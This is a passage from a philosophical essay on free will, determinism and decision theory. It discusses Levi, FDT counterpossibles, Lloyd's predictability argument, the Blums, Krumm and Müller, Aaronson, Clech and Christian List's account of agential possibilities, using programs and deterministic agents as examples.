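Levi concludes that an agent cannot use the probabilities it assigns to its options while deliberating to work out expected values, which makes them useless for deliberation. This is more modest than the slogan, since he doesn't say that assigning them is incoherent.

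In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects the thesis that agents can't assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. One of his objections is that gaps in an agent's probabilities would spread. Suppose he is deciding whether to go on holiday to Italy or Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to his wife's worrying either. He also finds it odd that onlookers could assign probabilities to his choice when he can't, even though he has better evidence about it.

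Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common whenever someone takes time to revise an opinion. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and she is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%, and there is no new figure yet. They allow that her mind might keep the old figure, marked as out of date. They think much of the dispute is about whether to call such a record a degree of belief.

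A program can easily work this way, with one part storing a forecast of the program's choice and another comparing the options without reading that forecast. The forecast matters only if it affects the comparison, as it did in the EDT agent that took both boxes because it was certain that it would. As Joyce argues against Levi, the forecast needn't affect the comparison under CDT, because CDT never uses the probability of the agent's own act. Levi's thesis is most convincing as a design rule that a forecast of an agent's choice shouldn't affect how the agent rates its options.

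Taken literally, even the weak thesis seems too strong. Demski and Garrabrant note that a person offered \$5 or \$10 knows that she will take the \$10. If asked about taking the \$5, she may say something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind", but she still sees that it would leave her with less money. Levi could answer that she has already finished deliberating, but she is still certain of her own act while judging the other option correctly, which is hard to achieve in formal agents. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody understands yet.

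### Supposing the impossible

Under FDT, an agent supposes that its decision function has a different output. What a function outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact, so if the supposition is false, it is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being 7337. Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Lewis's method of looking for the most similar possible world doesn't help here, because although a small miracle would be enough for the judge to raise his hand, no miracle could change the result of a sum.

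People seem to reason sensibly about some impossible suppositions. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no computer can quickly solve some of the problems in a class called NP. Soares and Fallenstein observe that we can work out how the internet's encryption would fail if this belief were false, and that the reasoning would still seem good after someone had proved the belief true. Yet in standard logic, every conclusion follows equally from an impossible supposition.

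Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts to do better are the proof-based agent and an extension of Pearl's causal graphs. In the extension, called a "logical graph", the agent's algorithm is a variable with arrows to every place where the algorithm runs. The agent evaluates an option by setting that variable and tracing the effects. The graph is easy to draw for two identical programs in a prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to draw if the other program is written in another language or deliberately disguised, because something has to recognise that it is the same algorithm. It is harder still if the other program tends to agree with the agent but doesn't contain a copy of it. In such cases, they do not know how a change to one algorithm's output should affect other algorithms, and they say it is unclear whether the question is meaningful.

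Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT takes such a graph as given. They say that how to construct one from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) concludes that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn what it needs to know.

Kocurek is more optimistic, arguing that most human beings can follow FDT without supposing anything impossible. Someone who doesn't know exactly how she makes decisions can suppose that *whatever procedure she uses* recommends taking one box. This could easily have been true, since she could have used a different procedure. She supposes something impossible only if she has a particular function in mind, is sure that it is hers, and supposes that it had a different output. People are rarely in that position, but a program that can read its own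 source code may well be.

For such programs, he points to several accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to Lewis's ranking of possible ones, while others add mathematical facts to causal graphs. Kocurek helped develop another, on which we suppose something impossible by reinterpreting the words that express it. For example, we could suppose that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 by letting "+" stand for a slightly different operation. Many operations would give that answer, including one that matches ordinary addition on every other sum and one whose answers are always one too high. Kocurek says that which reinterpretations are reasonable depends on the context, and he leaves open which account is best.

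He also suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs or rankings give them the best results in typical situations. That might work well in practice, but the example of the applicant for the security job shows that what an agent learns from trying an option occasionally may not hold once it takes that option routinely.

A deterministic program can still have options. The agent that takes the \$5 has SDFW because it compared the consequences of two actions and acted on the result. It was badly wrong about one of them, but McCarthy's definition doesn't require the comparison to be correct. We can also easily tell from outside what the agent could have got. If we cut its output wire and send the signal for the \$10, it gets \$10. Demski and Garrabrant remark that this is easy for us because we already separated the agent from the rest of its world when we set up the problem.

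Yudkowsky and Soares show that EDT, CDT and FDT give the same advice whenever an agent's act is correlated only with its decision procedure and the act's own effects. This condition holds for many ordinary choices, but not when the agent's programmers, rivals or copies can anticipate what it will do.

Suppose a program in Newcomb's problem considers taking only box B but takes both boxes, finds box B empty, and leaves with \$1,000. Followers of CDT and FDT can agree that taking only box B was one of its options, that it evaluated this option, and that its code and input determined its choice. But followers of CDT think it would have got nothing by taking only box B, since the box was empty, while followers of FDT think the box would very probably have held a million dollars.

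## Whether being hard to predict makes an agent free

Some deterministic agents, such as the one with the chicken rule, cannot work out their own choices in advance. Some scientists, including the physicist Seth Lloyd, think such limits explain why people believe in free will. Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that no program can predict every decision-maker, and that a deterministic agent cannot always predict itself. Like McCarthy, he thinks randomness doesn't help.

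### No program predicts every decider

Lloyd defines a decider as anything that takes in what it needs to make a decision, processes it and issues the decision. He considers only yes-or-no decisions and treats deciders as programs. He includes animals, because a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a dog's brain while the dog decides whether to fight or flee.

Number all the possible deciders, and number all the questions too. Let $d(k)$ be decider $d$'s answer to question $k$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some deciders never finish, so a perfect predictor would have to compute

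$$f(d,k) = \begin{cases} d(k) & \text{if } d \text{ answers question } k, \\ F & \text{if it never does.} \end{cases}$$

Lloyd derives the impossibility of this from Turing's proof about halting. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Suppose that some program computes $f$ correctly for every $d$ and $k$.
2. Use it to build a new decider, $g$. Given question $k$, $g$ runs the predictor to find $f(k,k)$, the forecast of what decider number $k$ will answer to question number $k$.
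3. If the forecast is 1, $g$ answers 0. If the forecast is 0 or $F$, $g$ answers 1.
4. Since $g$ is a decider, it has a number, $m$.
5. Ask $g$ question $m$. The forecast $f(m,m)$ is now about $g$'s own answer to this question, and $g$ gives a different answer.
6. So the predictor is wrong about $g$, which contradicts step 1.

Real deciders rarely have unlimited time. If a dog hasn't decided to flee by a certain point, it will have to fight. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a limit of $T$ steps, which depends on the length of its program and of the question, and counts silence as a no. Now there is a program that predicts every decider, since it can run the decider for $T$ steps and see what happens. But Lloyd shows, with a method that Hartmanis and Stearns published in 1965, that no such program always finishes within $T$ steps. If one did, $g$ could run it and reverse its forecast within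 the limit, and the contradiction would return. (Strictly, $g$ also needs a few steps to copy its question, so a general predictor might beat the limit by that much.)

When someone asks $g$ about itself, the predictor runs past the time limit. Since $g$ is waiting for the predictor, it misses the limit too, and its failure to answer counts as a no. The predictor can still give the correct answer, but only after the limit has passed.

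Lloyd applies the same argument to self-prediction. He gives each decider a second input, which can hold the description of any decider, including its own. Such a decider must sometimes fail to answer questions about its own future decisions if it has no time limit. When there is a time limit, working out what it will decide sometimes takes longer than deciding.

Lloyd concludes that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must put in, on average, at least as much computation as we do. His proof shows only that every general predictor is too slow for *some* decider, and his example is a decider that runs that same predictor. This doesn't support "on average", nor does it show that any particular person or chess program is hard to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile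 rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

The proof is also about the number of steps a prediction takes rather than the time, so someone who ran a chess program's code on a faster computer would know its move before the original had finished. Lloyd imagines a computer simulating a person's brain in this way and telling her what she will decide while she is still struggling to decide. He thinks she would find this demoralising, but she still couldn't have known the decision herself until she had made it.

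### Lloyd's four questions

Lloyd's "Turing test" for free will has four questions, which the candidate answers about itself:

1. **Am I a decider?** Even a thermostat is one.
2. **Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning?** Lloyd means any process that a computer could in principle simulate, including logic, ordinary language and human thought.
3. **Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?** A thermostat can't, because it has only two internal states and both are busy controlling the furnace.
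4. **Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?** This is a check on the other answers.

Lloyd says that a candidate that answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to *believe* that it has free will. He doesn't claim that passing shows the belief is true, or that the candidate is conscious. A trivial program could answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions, but Lloyd accepts this because the test is meant only for the candidate's own use. He thinks a phone's operating system meets the criteria, since it allocates memory and processor time to itself as well as to apps, and can't determine the result until it has run its algorithms.

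According to Lloyd, a candidate that answers yes to all four questions is lying. This claim is stronger than his theorem, which is that a decider can't predict *all* its decisions. Someone who has noticed that she always orders the same lunch can truthfully say that she usually knows what she will choose.

Not knowing the outcome also doesn't seem enough to explain the feeling of freedom. A person doing a long multiplication doesn't know the answer until she works it out, but she doesn't feel free to choose what it will be.

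### Believing in free will without having it

The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum reject this part of Lloyd's explanation. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), they say the feeling of free will comes from recognising that one has choices and that choosing between them will take more computation. This explains why multiplication doesn't feel free.

The Blums work with their own design for a "Conscious Turing Machine", which has many processors. At every tick of a clock, each processor enters a small piece of information, such as an idea or a question, in a competition. The winning piece goes into a tiny short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors. The Blums count these broadcasts as the machine's conscious thoughts. The original design uses random numbers, but the Blums replace these with pseudo-random ones to make the machine deterministic.

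They then give three definitions:

- **Free will** is the ability to violate physics. No animal or machine has it.
- **The feeling of free will** is the conscious thinking that goes on while the machine works out the consequences and usefulness of its possible actions.
- **The exercise of free will** is choosing whichever option the machine believes to be most useful.

Suppose the machine is playing chess. It broadcasts the question of which move to make, and various processors suggest moves and work out where they lead. This takes time, and until it is done, the machine doesn't know which move it will make, only that it will make the one it judges best. Afterwards it can describe the part of the process that it broadcast. Most of the computation never reached short-term memory, so the decision may seem to come from nowhere, but the machine can correctly report that the decision came from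 inside itself.

The Blums say that such a machine can "rightly and firmly believe in its own free will", but by their first definition this belief would be false. The machine can rightly believe that it has several options, can evaluate them, and will make the decision itself. That is roughly SDFW together with a partial record of the deliberation, and McCarthy would call it a kind of free will. The Blums also say they agree with the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who calls decisions "genuinely free" when they rest on unimpeded conscious deliberation, even though physical causes produce them. So they disagree with compatibilists mainly about terminology.

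The Blums' first definition is also stronger than most libertarians need. If the laws of physics left two outcomes open, a person could bring about either without violating any law. The Blums point out that nothing can violate the laws of a quantum world either, so by their definition free will would be impossible even if determinism were false.

### Systems without shortcuts

Lloyd's proof relies on a rather artificial decider. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram claimed more broadly that for many ordinary systems, one can find out what they will do only by working through practically every step. He calls this computational irreducibility. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) contrasts such systems with the orbit of a gas planet, which astronomers can predict from a few equations without following the planet's molecules.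 Similarly, automaton 2 in McCarthy and Hayes's example is in state $t + 1$ at every time $t$ after the start, so we can give its state at time one million without running it. Wolfram suspects that computational irreducibility is the origin of the "apparent freedom of human will".

Wolfram gave examples of computational irreducibility but no exact definition. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one. They call a function $f$ irreducible if every efficient way of computing $f(n)$ essentially has to compute $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on up to $f(n-1)$ first. Krumm and Müller say it is unclear how many functions meet this definition, or whether it suits the study of free agency.

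Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, objected that Wolfram's account is "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". It may explain why people's wills seem free, but it doesn't follow that they are. This objection seems decisive against irreducibility as a *definition* of free will. Wolfram's examples were cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, and nothing in them compares options. Greedy John, by contrast, has SDFW even though anyone who knows the two sums of money can predict him completely.

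Lloyd largely avoids the objection because he is explaining the belief in free will. He says compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain its central illusion.

### The cook and the safe

Krumm and Müller want a computational idea that bears on whether agents actually are free. They imagine John, a talented cook who makes one of thousands of possible breakfasts depending on his mood. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he remembers travelling in Vietnam and makes pho.

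Suppose physics is deterministic and a computer can simulate it exactly. One night we scan John and his whole apartment, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer work out what he will cook for breakfast. If it finishes before breakfast, we show him the prediction. If it takes longer, we open the safe in front of him afterwards. Either way, we might tell him that the computer's result depended only on last night's physical state, so his thoughts and feelings this morning made no difference.

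Krumm and Müller think John has the same reason to worry about a late prediction as about an early one, because in both cases it seems possible to reproduce his decision without something he regards as essential to it. They therefore ask whether the computer, whatever its speed, had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. If it did, and if we identify John with the pattern of thoughts and feelings in his brain rather than with the matter that carries it, then the safe contained John a second time, and he was the source of the decision in both places. They call this computational sourcehood.

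To make the question precise, they turn to Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A *universal* Turing machine $U$ can do the work of any other. Given a description $p_T$ of a machine $T$ and an input $x$, it outputs whatever $T$ would output:

$$U(p_T, x) = T(x).$$

Krumm and Müller conjecture that for a large class of machines $T$, *every* universal machine must, on most inputs, go through exact copies of $T$'s successive states to get the answer, however long it takes. They show that a standard textbook machine does this. If $C_T(x,t)$ is the complete state of $T$ after $t$ steps, there is a simple decoding rule $\varphi$ such that

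$$C_T(x,t) = \varphi\big(C_U(\langle p_T, x\rangle, \tau_T(t))\big),$$

where $\langle p_T, x\rangle$ is the input to $U$ and $\tau_T(t)$ is the time at which $U$ finishes simulating step $t$. In other words, someone watching $U$ can read off everything $T$ would have done, in order.

The conjecture can't hold for every $T$. For example, a machine might compute an enormous prime number, discard it and output nothing. A universal machine could include a special check for this machine and output nothing immediately. So the conjecture has to exclude machines that do unnecessary computation, and Krumm and Müller haven't yet defined the class that remains.

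They also need to specify which decoding rules are allowed, and this turns out to be harder:

| Decoding rules allowed | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| None, so the states must match as they stand | A machine simulates only machines that go through exactly the same states as it does |
| Any rule that a program can compute | A clock that only counts its own steps "simulates" every machine |
| Only rules that run in time proportional to the data they read | The clock still "simulates" every machine |
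| Only rules that are simple in an intuitive sense | A universal machine that encrypts its working seems not to count as simulating the machines it runs |

The clock is a machine that ignores its input and makes one more mark on its tape at each step. A decoding rule can count the marks, run $T$ for that many steps, and report the result, so the rule does all the simulating and the clock supplies only the number of steps. The encrypting machine, by contrast, does run $T$ step by step, but it scrambles the parts of $T$'s working memory that it isn't using, with a key that takes exponentially long to compute, so no simple rule could recover $T$'s state. Krumm and Müller present this second argument as informal and list three assumptions it needs.

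Finally, they suggest requiring decoding rules to preserve structure, so that when two states of $T$ are similar, similar states of $U$ represent them. The clock fails this requirement if similarity means differing in few symbols. But they doubt that this is the best measure of similarity, and they leave the conjecture open. So far they have shown that several natural ways of stating it fail, but not that a person, or any interesting class of programs, has computational sourcehood.

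Even a proof would show less about freedom than the story of the safe suggests. The tic-tac-toe table reproduces every move of the look-ahead program without looking ahead, but the program still chose its moves by looking ahead. If somebody found a shortcut for predicting John's breakfast, his memories of his wife would still have caused the omelette in his kitchen, so he would be wrong to conclude that his thoughts made no difference. And if a hurricane has no shortcut, an exact simulation of it must contain a copy of the hurricane, so the hurricane would be the source of its own path in the same sense. Krumm and Müller say they are formalising only one aspect of free agency, and a hurricane lacks others, such as having options.

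### Machines that could predict a person

Scott Aaronson thinks predictability does matter, though not the kind Lloyd discusses. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he points out that limits like Lloyd's don't stop an outside predictor slightly more powerful than the decider. In Lloyd's time-limited version, for example, a predictor with enough extra steps is always right.

Aaronson distinguishes two kinds of compatibilism. *Weak* compatibilism holds that someone can have free will in a universe that runs on impersonal laws. *Strong* compatibilism adds that she could have it even if somebody built a machine that predicted all her choices and she could check the predictions afterwards. Aaronson accepts the weak view and rejects the strong one. Such a machine would worry him, although an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle does not.

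Aaronson means "Knightian" unpredictability, named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities. A radioactive atom is unpredictable only in the first sense, because physics gives the exact probability that it will decay within an hour. Aaronson regards Knightian unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for free will, so in his view connecting a chess program to a radioactive source wouldn't give it free will.

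People might be unpredictable in this sense if their decisions depend on fine quantum details that go back to the initial state of the universe. Under the no-cloning theorem, no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so it might be impossible to scan a brain accurately enough to predict it. Aaronson offers this as a possibility to investigate. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* notes that if the mind is mostly classical, a computer could predict most of a person's decisions.

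Aaronson's requirement would rule out every deterministic program in this debate, since anyone with the code and the input can run a copy. The forum discussion *[link] Scott Aaronson on free will* includes the reply that even if nobody can copy a human mind, people may one day build minds that can be copied. McCarthy's view is stronger here, because Aaronson would have to deny such a mind free will, even if it deliberated exactly as we do, over a hardware fact that made no difference to its reasoning.

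Another reply is that being predictable is often a result of choosing well. In a comment on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy writes that she uses what she knows to find the plan that best serves her goals. She has reasons for what she does, so she is largely predictable. Christian List doesn't require unpredictability for free will either. He replies to those who do by arguing that people are often predictable because they act for reasons. We can predict that a friend won't steal from us because we know how she thinks, and it would be odd to say that she becomes freer as we become less sure of her.

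Aaronson could answer that knowing a friend is honest is very different from having a machine that predicts every word she will say. Many people would be disturbed by such a machine, though few would mind a friend knowing they are honest. But much of their worry would be about how others could use the machine. Its owner could cheat them in negotiations, or arrange their circumstances so that they made the choices the owner wanted. A computer that never left the safe would give nobody this power, and it is much less clear that its existence would make John any less free.

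### The demand for an ultimate source

Some incompatibilists would say that John's freedom doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict him. They require a free agent to be the *ultimate* source of his choices, and John's choice of breakfast traces back to conditions that existed before his birth. Some philosophers think ordinary experience supports this requirement. *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* discusses Horgan's claim that when we act, we experience the movement as coming from ourselves, not from our own mental states. But philosophers disagree about whether such an experience conflicts with determinism.

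Yudkowsky answers the demand in his 2008 essay *The Ultimate Source*. A person stands outside a burning orphanage, agonises, and finally runs in to save a child. Suppose she wouldn't have done so if her parents hadn't taught her to help others. Yudkowsky gives several reasons for denying that her parents made the decision:

- If they had raised her differently, a different sort of person would have been standing there, and that person would have made a different decision.
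- If they had raised her differently but she had somehow ended up with exactly the same brain, she would still have run in. Her parents affect the decision only through what she is now.
- Events don't have a single true cause. Her decision, her upbringing and natural selection can all be causes of the rescue, so finding an earlier cause doesn't remove the later one.

He also argues that motives can be decisive together even if none is decisive alone, just as all of a person's neurons together may control her choice although no single neuron does. Someone who overlooks this may look back on a hard decision and find that no single motive forced it, since a stronger one could always have overridden it. She then concludes that something beyond all her motives must have decided.

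These are good reasons to think that a determined agent can be *a* source of what it does. They also answer the worry that the programmer, not the chess program, chose the knight move. The programmer wrote the scoring rule, but may never have considered this position and may be a much weaker player. Yet Yudkowsky's second reason applies equally to a thermostat, whose history affects the furnace only through the thermostat's present state. And an incompatibilist can accept that a free action has causes other than the agent, and still claim that earlier conditions must not have been *sufficient* for it.

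Jérôme Clech, a colonel and researcher in the French Air and Space Force, defends a requirement of this kind in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, a preprint dated 23 September 2026. He grants that a deterministic agent can have "functional attribution", meaning that its acts come from its own reasons, dispositions and control mechanisms. He thinks this may be enough for practices such as praise, blame and deterrence. But he holds that "ultimate sourcehood" also requires that an act not follow from the complete conditions and mechanisms in place beforehand.

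Clech doesn't think an agent is free just because its acts are hard to compute. If a deterministic procedure inside the agent determines an act, the act is fixed however long the procedure takes to run. For the same reason, he denies that Krumm and Müller's sourcehood is enough for freedom. Predicting John's breakfast might require a simulation that reproduces every thought he has, but if his state the night before fixed what he would eat, he still fails Clech's condition.

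This clearly states what compatibilism leaves out, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the missing part. Clech's condition simply excludes determinism. He also requires the act to be attributable to the agent, because he recognises that an undetermined event may be mere chance. He admits that his mathematics can't supply attributability and that each application needs its own theory of it. He therefore doesn't resolve the dilemma of determinism and chance.

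The preprint also contains an argument that P ≠ NP. Roughly speaking, P contains the problems that computers can solve quickly and NP those whose solutions they can check quickly, and whether the two are the same is a famous open question. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose a fast program could predict exactly what agents of Clech's kind will do, in every case.
2. Somebody could run it beside such an agent and record the prediction before the act, without influencing the agent.
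3. The act would then no longer be the first thing to single out one option from the others, which is part of what Clech means by a free act.
4. But a device that doesn't influence the agent shouldn't affect whether its act is free. So no fast program can make these predictions.
5. Suppose also that every act leaves a short record that a computer can check quickly, and that no record of a different act would pass the check. Then finding such a record in advance is a problem whose solutions are quick to check but not quick to find, and P ≠ NP.

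The conclusion depends on some agents satisfying all these assumptions. Clech says he hasn't shown that humans do, so he doesn't claim to have solved the problem. He also says that one can reject steps 2 and 4.

Step 3 is at least as doubtful. On Clech's account, a prediction counts against the agent if and only if it is available to someone involved in the decision. Suppose John lives in an indeterministic world and meets all of Clech's other conditions. He chooses his breakfast freely if a correct prediction of it stays locked in the safe, but not if a silent assistant in his kitchen has read it, even though he has the same thoughts and makes the same omelette in both cases.

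## Choice described at the level of the agent

The computer in John's safe predicts his breakfast from a physical scan of his apartment. If the physical state recorded in that scan determines what he will cook, most incompatibilists would say that he could not have cooked anything else. Christian List thinks this conclusion relies on the wrong description. He holds that what John can do depends on a description that includes appetite, memories and breakfast, which a description of particles leaves out.

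### Three conditions

On List's account, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

He takes these conditions, which don't include consciousness, from everyday and legal practice. A judge wants to distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and doesn't ask whether the defendant could have broken a law of nature or controlled everything that shaped his character.

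List decides whether a system meets them by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it that way. This builds on Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. We take this stance when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance is by definition an intentional system.

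List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability itself.

List also holds that free will requires alternative possibilities, a requirement Dennett drops in some of his writings. Dennett's example is Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett thinks Luther chose freely even though he could not have done otherwise. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

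List insists on alternatives mainly because explanations of behaviour presuppose them. List (2023) argues in *Agential possibilities* that we can't make sense of why taxi drivers take us where we ask, or why shoppers respond to prices, unless we treat them as agents choosing between options. To explain a vote, for example, political scientists assume that the voter could vote for any of several parties, compares them, and picks one on that basis.

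List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adds that an option the agent doesn't take can still affect what the agent does. Suppose a restaurant adds a very expensive wine to its menu, and more diners then order the second most expensive. List finds this hard to understand unless the diners could, in at least a thin sense, have ordered the new wine. But greedy John also weighs an option that his preferences rule out. The effect shows that the diners considered the new wine, which an incompatibilist can accept.

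### Two futures from one rule

To show that determinism leaves room for such options, List uses a model of a system that is deterministic when described in full detail but indeterministic when described more coarsely. A small version needs only four micro-states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each a complete description of the system's smallest parts. Suppose they are states of a woman at breakfast. At the less detailed level of psychology, she has only three possible macro-states: undecided, drinking tea and drinking coffee.

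| Micro-state now | Next micro-state | Macro-state now | Next macro-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $c$ | Undecided | Tea |
| $b$ | $d$ | Undecided | Coffee |
| $c$ | $c$ | Tea | Tea |
| $d$ | $d$ | Coffee | Coffee |

Each micro-state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic at the micro-level. But the macro-state "undecided" includes both $a$ and $b$, which lead to different drinks, so it has two possible futures.

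List makes this precise with histories, which assign a state to each moment. Let $h_t$ be the part of history $h$ up to time $t$. A set of possible histories is deterministic if, for any two of them and any time $t$,

$$h_t = h'_t \;\Rightarrow\; h = h'.$$

In a deterministic system, histories that have matched so far will always match. The micro-histories $(a, c, c, \dots)$ and $(b, d, d, \dots)$ meet this condition because they differ from the start. The corresponding macro-histories are (undecided, tea, tea, …) and (undecided, coffee, coffee, …), which match at first and then differ.

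An action is "agentially possible" at a given time if the agent performs it in some possible macro-history that matches the actual one up to that time. While the woman is undecided, choosing tea and choosing coffee are both agentially possible, although only one is physically possible.

This definition handles Danielle's case better than McCarthy's cut wires did. Her inability to want to touch a blond dog is part of her psychology, so it belongs in her macro-state. She doesn't pick up the blond puppy in any macro-history that starts from that state, so by this definition she can't pick it up. List rejects the conditional analysis partly because of cases like this.

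List draws support from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who argued that "can" always means "can in view of" something, which the speaker often leaves unsaid. We can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of our bank balance. According to List, someone who says that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar means that he could have in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the full physical history of the world. McCarthy and Hayes also thought that "can" has several useful meanings, but List thinks one of them is right for free will.

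### Whether the openness is only ignorance

The obvious objection is that the woman is in fact in either $a$ or $b$. If she is in $a$, she is going to drink tea, and coffee seems possible only to someone who doesn't know her micro-state. Jesús Zamora, a reader of List's Brains Blog post *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, makes this objection with a weather example. Measuring temperature, pressure and wind for every square metre of the Earth's surface would not be enough to determine whether it will rain in a particular place tomorrow. Zamora says this doesn't mean that the atmosphere has several real futures, only that the description is incomplete.

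List gives three answers in the post:

- The objection only repeats that the system is deterministic at the micro-level, which he never denied. Macro-level indeterminism means that the *macro-state* doesn't fix what follows, and that remains true.
- We should regard as real whatever our best explanations at each level can't do without. If psychology needs several possible futures, we have the same kind of reason to believe in them as physicists have to believe in fields.
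- There may be no lowest level. List and Marcus Pivato described a consistent, though hypothetical, hierarchy of levels without a bottom, deterministic at the even-numbered levels and indeterministic at the odd-numbered ones. One couldn't say whether such a world was deterministic without naming a level.

The third answer doesn't help with programs, because we can stipulate a lowest level at which the machine's state and code fix everything. The first answer is correct but doesn't resolve the worry about free will, because micro-states fix macro-states. Van Inwagen can therefore take $P_0$ and $L$ from physics and still derive that the judge's hand stays down. List has to say that this derivation has no bearing on what the judge can do as an agent.

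Several critics deny that the physical and agent levels can be separated so neatly. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions he says List is committed to, and argues that in this model physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an example called the "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information can bear on what is possible for an agent.

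Peck argues in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism* that List is still committed to a hypothetical notion of possibility, which List wanted to avoid. The four-state example suggests why one might think so. If the woman was in $a$, "she could have had coffee" is true because she *would* have had coffee *if* she had been in $b$. As *No Easy Compatibilism* notes, compatibilists who defend the ability to do otherwise usually deny that the past is fixed or deny that the laws are, and many philosophers find either denial unacceptable. List keeps the laws fixed but keeps the past fixed only at the macro-level.

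List's second answer is the strongest, but it relies on psychology, not on the model. The weather also branches at the macro-level, and nobody thinks that a storm chooses. He agrees that openness isn't enough and says that psychology describes the availability of options, not randomness, but the model represents both in the same way.

Christopher Taylor and Dennett had already proposed something similar. According to List, they contrast a "narrow method" of deciding what is possible with a "broad" one that also considers worlds slightly different from ours. By the broad method, an agent in a deterministic world could have done otherwise if she does otherwise in one of these nearby worlds. List says one might find this somewhat ad hoc. His own version allows only differences that leave the macro-state and its history unchanged. This is more precise, but whether an agent could have done otherwise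 then depends heavily on what the macro-state includes.

### Agents that always do what they prefer

Suppose the woman's macro-state includes a preference for tea. If people always did what they preferred, no possible macro-history would lead from that state to coffee, so she would have no alternative even in List's sense. List accepts that determinism at the level of psychology would rule out free will, but says we have little reason to expect it. Genes, upbringing and the like explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour, and people sometimes act against their own preferences.

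That is a reasonable assumption about people, but a programmer can build an agent that always follows its preferences. Greedy John's preferences belong in his macro-state, and from that state he always takes the \$2 million. We explain his choice by saying that he had two options and preferred one, but by List's formal definition he had only one, since no physical history with the same macro-history so far leads to the other. The chess program also has only one option if we include its scores in its macro-state, because any arrangement of electrons that realises those scores will lead it to play the knight move.

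List answers by separating what is possible for an agent from what is rational. List and Rabinowicz (2014) say in *Two Intuitions about Free Will* that free will is widely thought to require both that the agent could act otherwise and that the agent endorses the choice. On this view, Luther could have recanted, but refusing was the only option he could endorse.

This helps only if recanting was agentially possible, meaning that some physically possible Luther with the same convictions and psychological history recants. There may be such a Luther, but the fact that decision theorists would list recanting among Luther's options doesn't show that there is. Even if there is, it isn't clear why this makes the actual Luther freer. A commenter on List's post suggests that indeterminism would make people's choices less reliable as expressions of who they are and what they want.

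Kokko (2025), in *The paradox of freedom*, agrees with List that a system can be deterministic at one level and not at another, but argues that indeterminism takes away control over a choice to the extent that it affects the choice. He identifies freedom with responsiveness to reasons. On this view, Luther could be free because he would have recanted if someone had given him a good enough reason, even if he would never have recanted in exactly the state of mind he was in. This seems to me a better defence of his freedom than saying that he could have recanted with no better reason than he actually had.

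### What makes the difference to an action

Responsiveness to reasons is close to List's third condition, causal control. His example is a committee member who intends to vote yes and raises her arm. Her intention is the "difference-making cause" of the movement if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If she had not had the intention, she would not have raised her arm.
2. If she had had the intention in other, similar circumstances, she would also have raised it.

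Her exact brain state fails the first test. If one irrelevant neuron had fired a moment later, her brain state would have been different, but she would still have intended to vote yes and would still have raised her arm. So her brain state was sufficient for the movement but too specific to be what made the difference, while her intention was specific enough.

List also puts this in terms of control variables, which are quantities or states whose changes lead to systematic changes in something else. A radio's volume knob is a control variable for its loudness, but the position of any one electron in it is not. The philosopher John Campbell argues that psychological states are control variables for what people do, and that nothing at the physical level is. In support, List points out that giving people information or motives usually influences them more effectively than acting directly on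 their brains.

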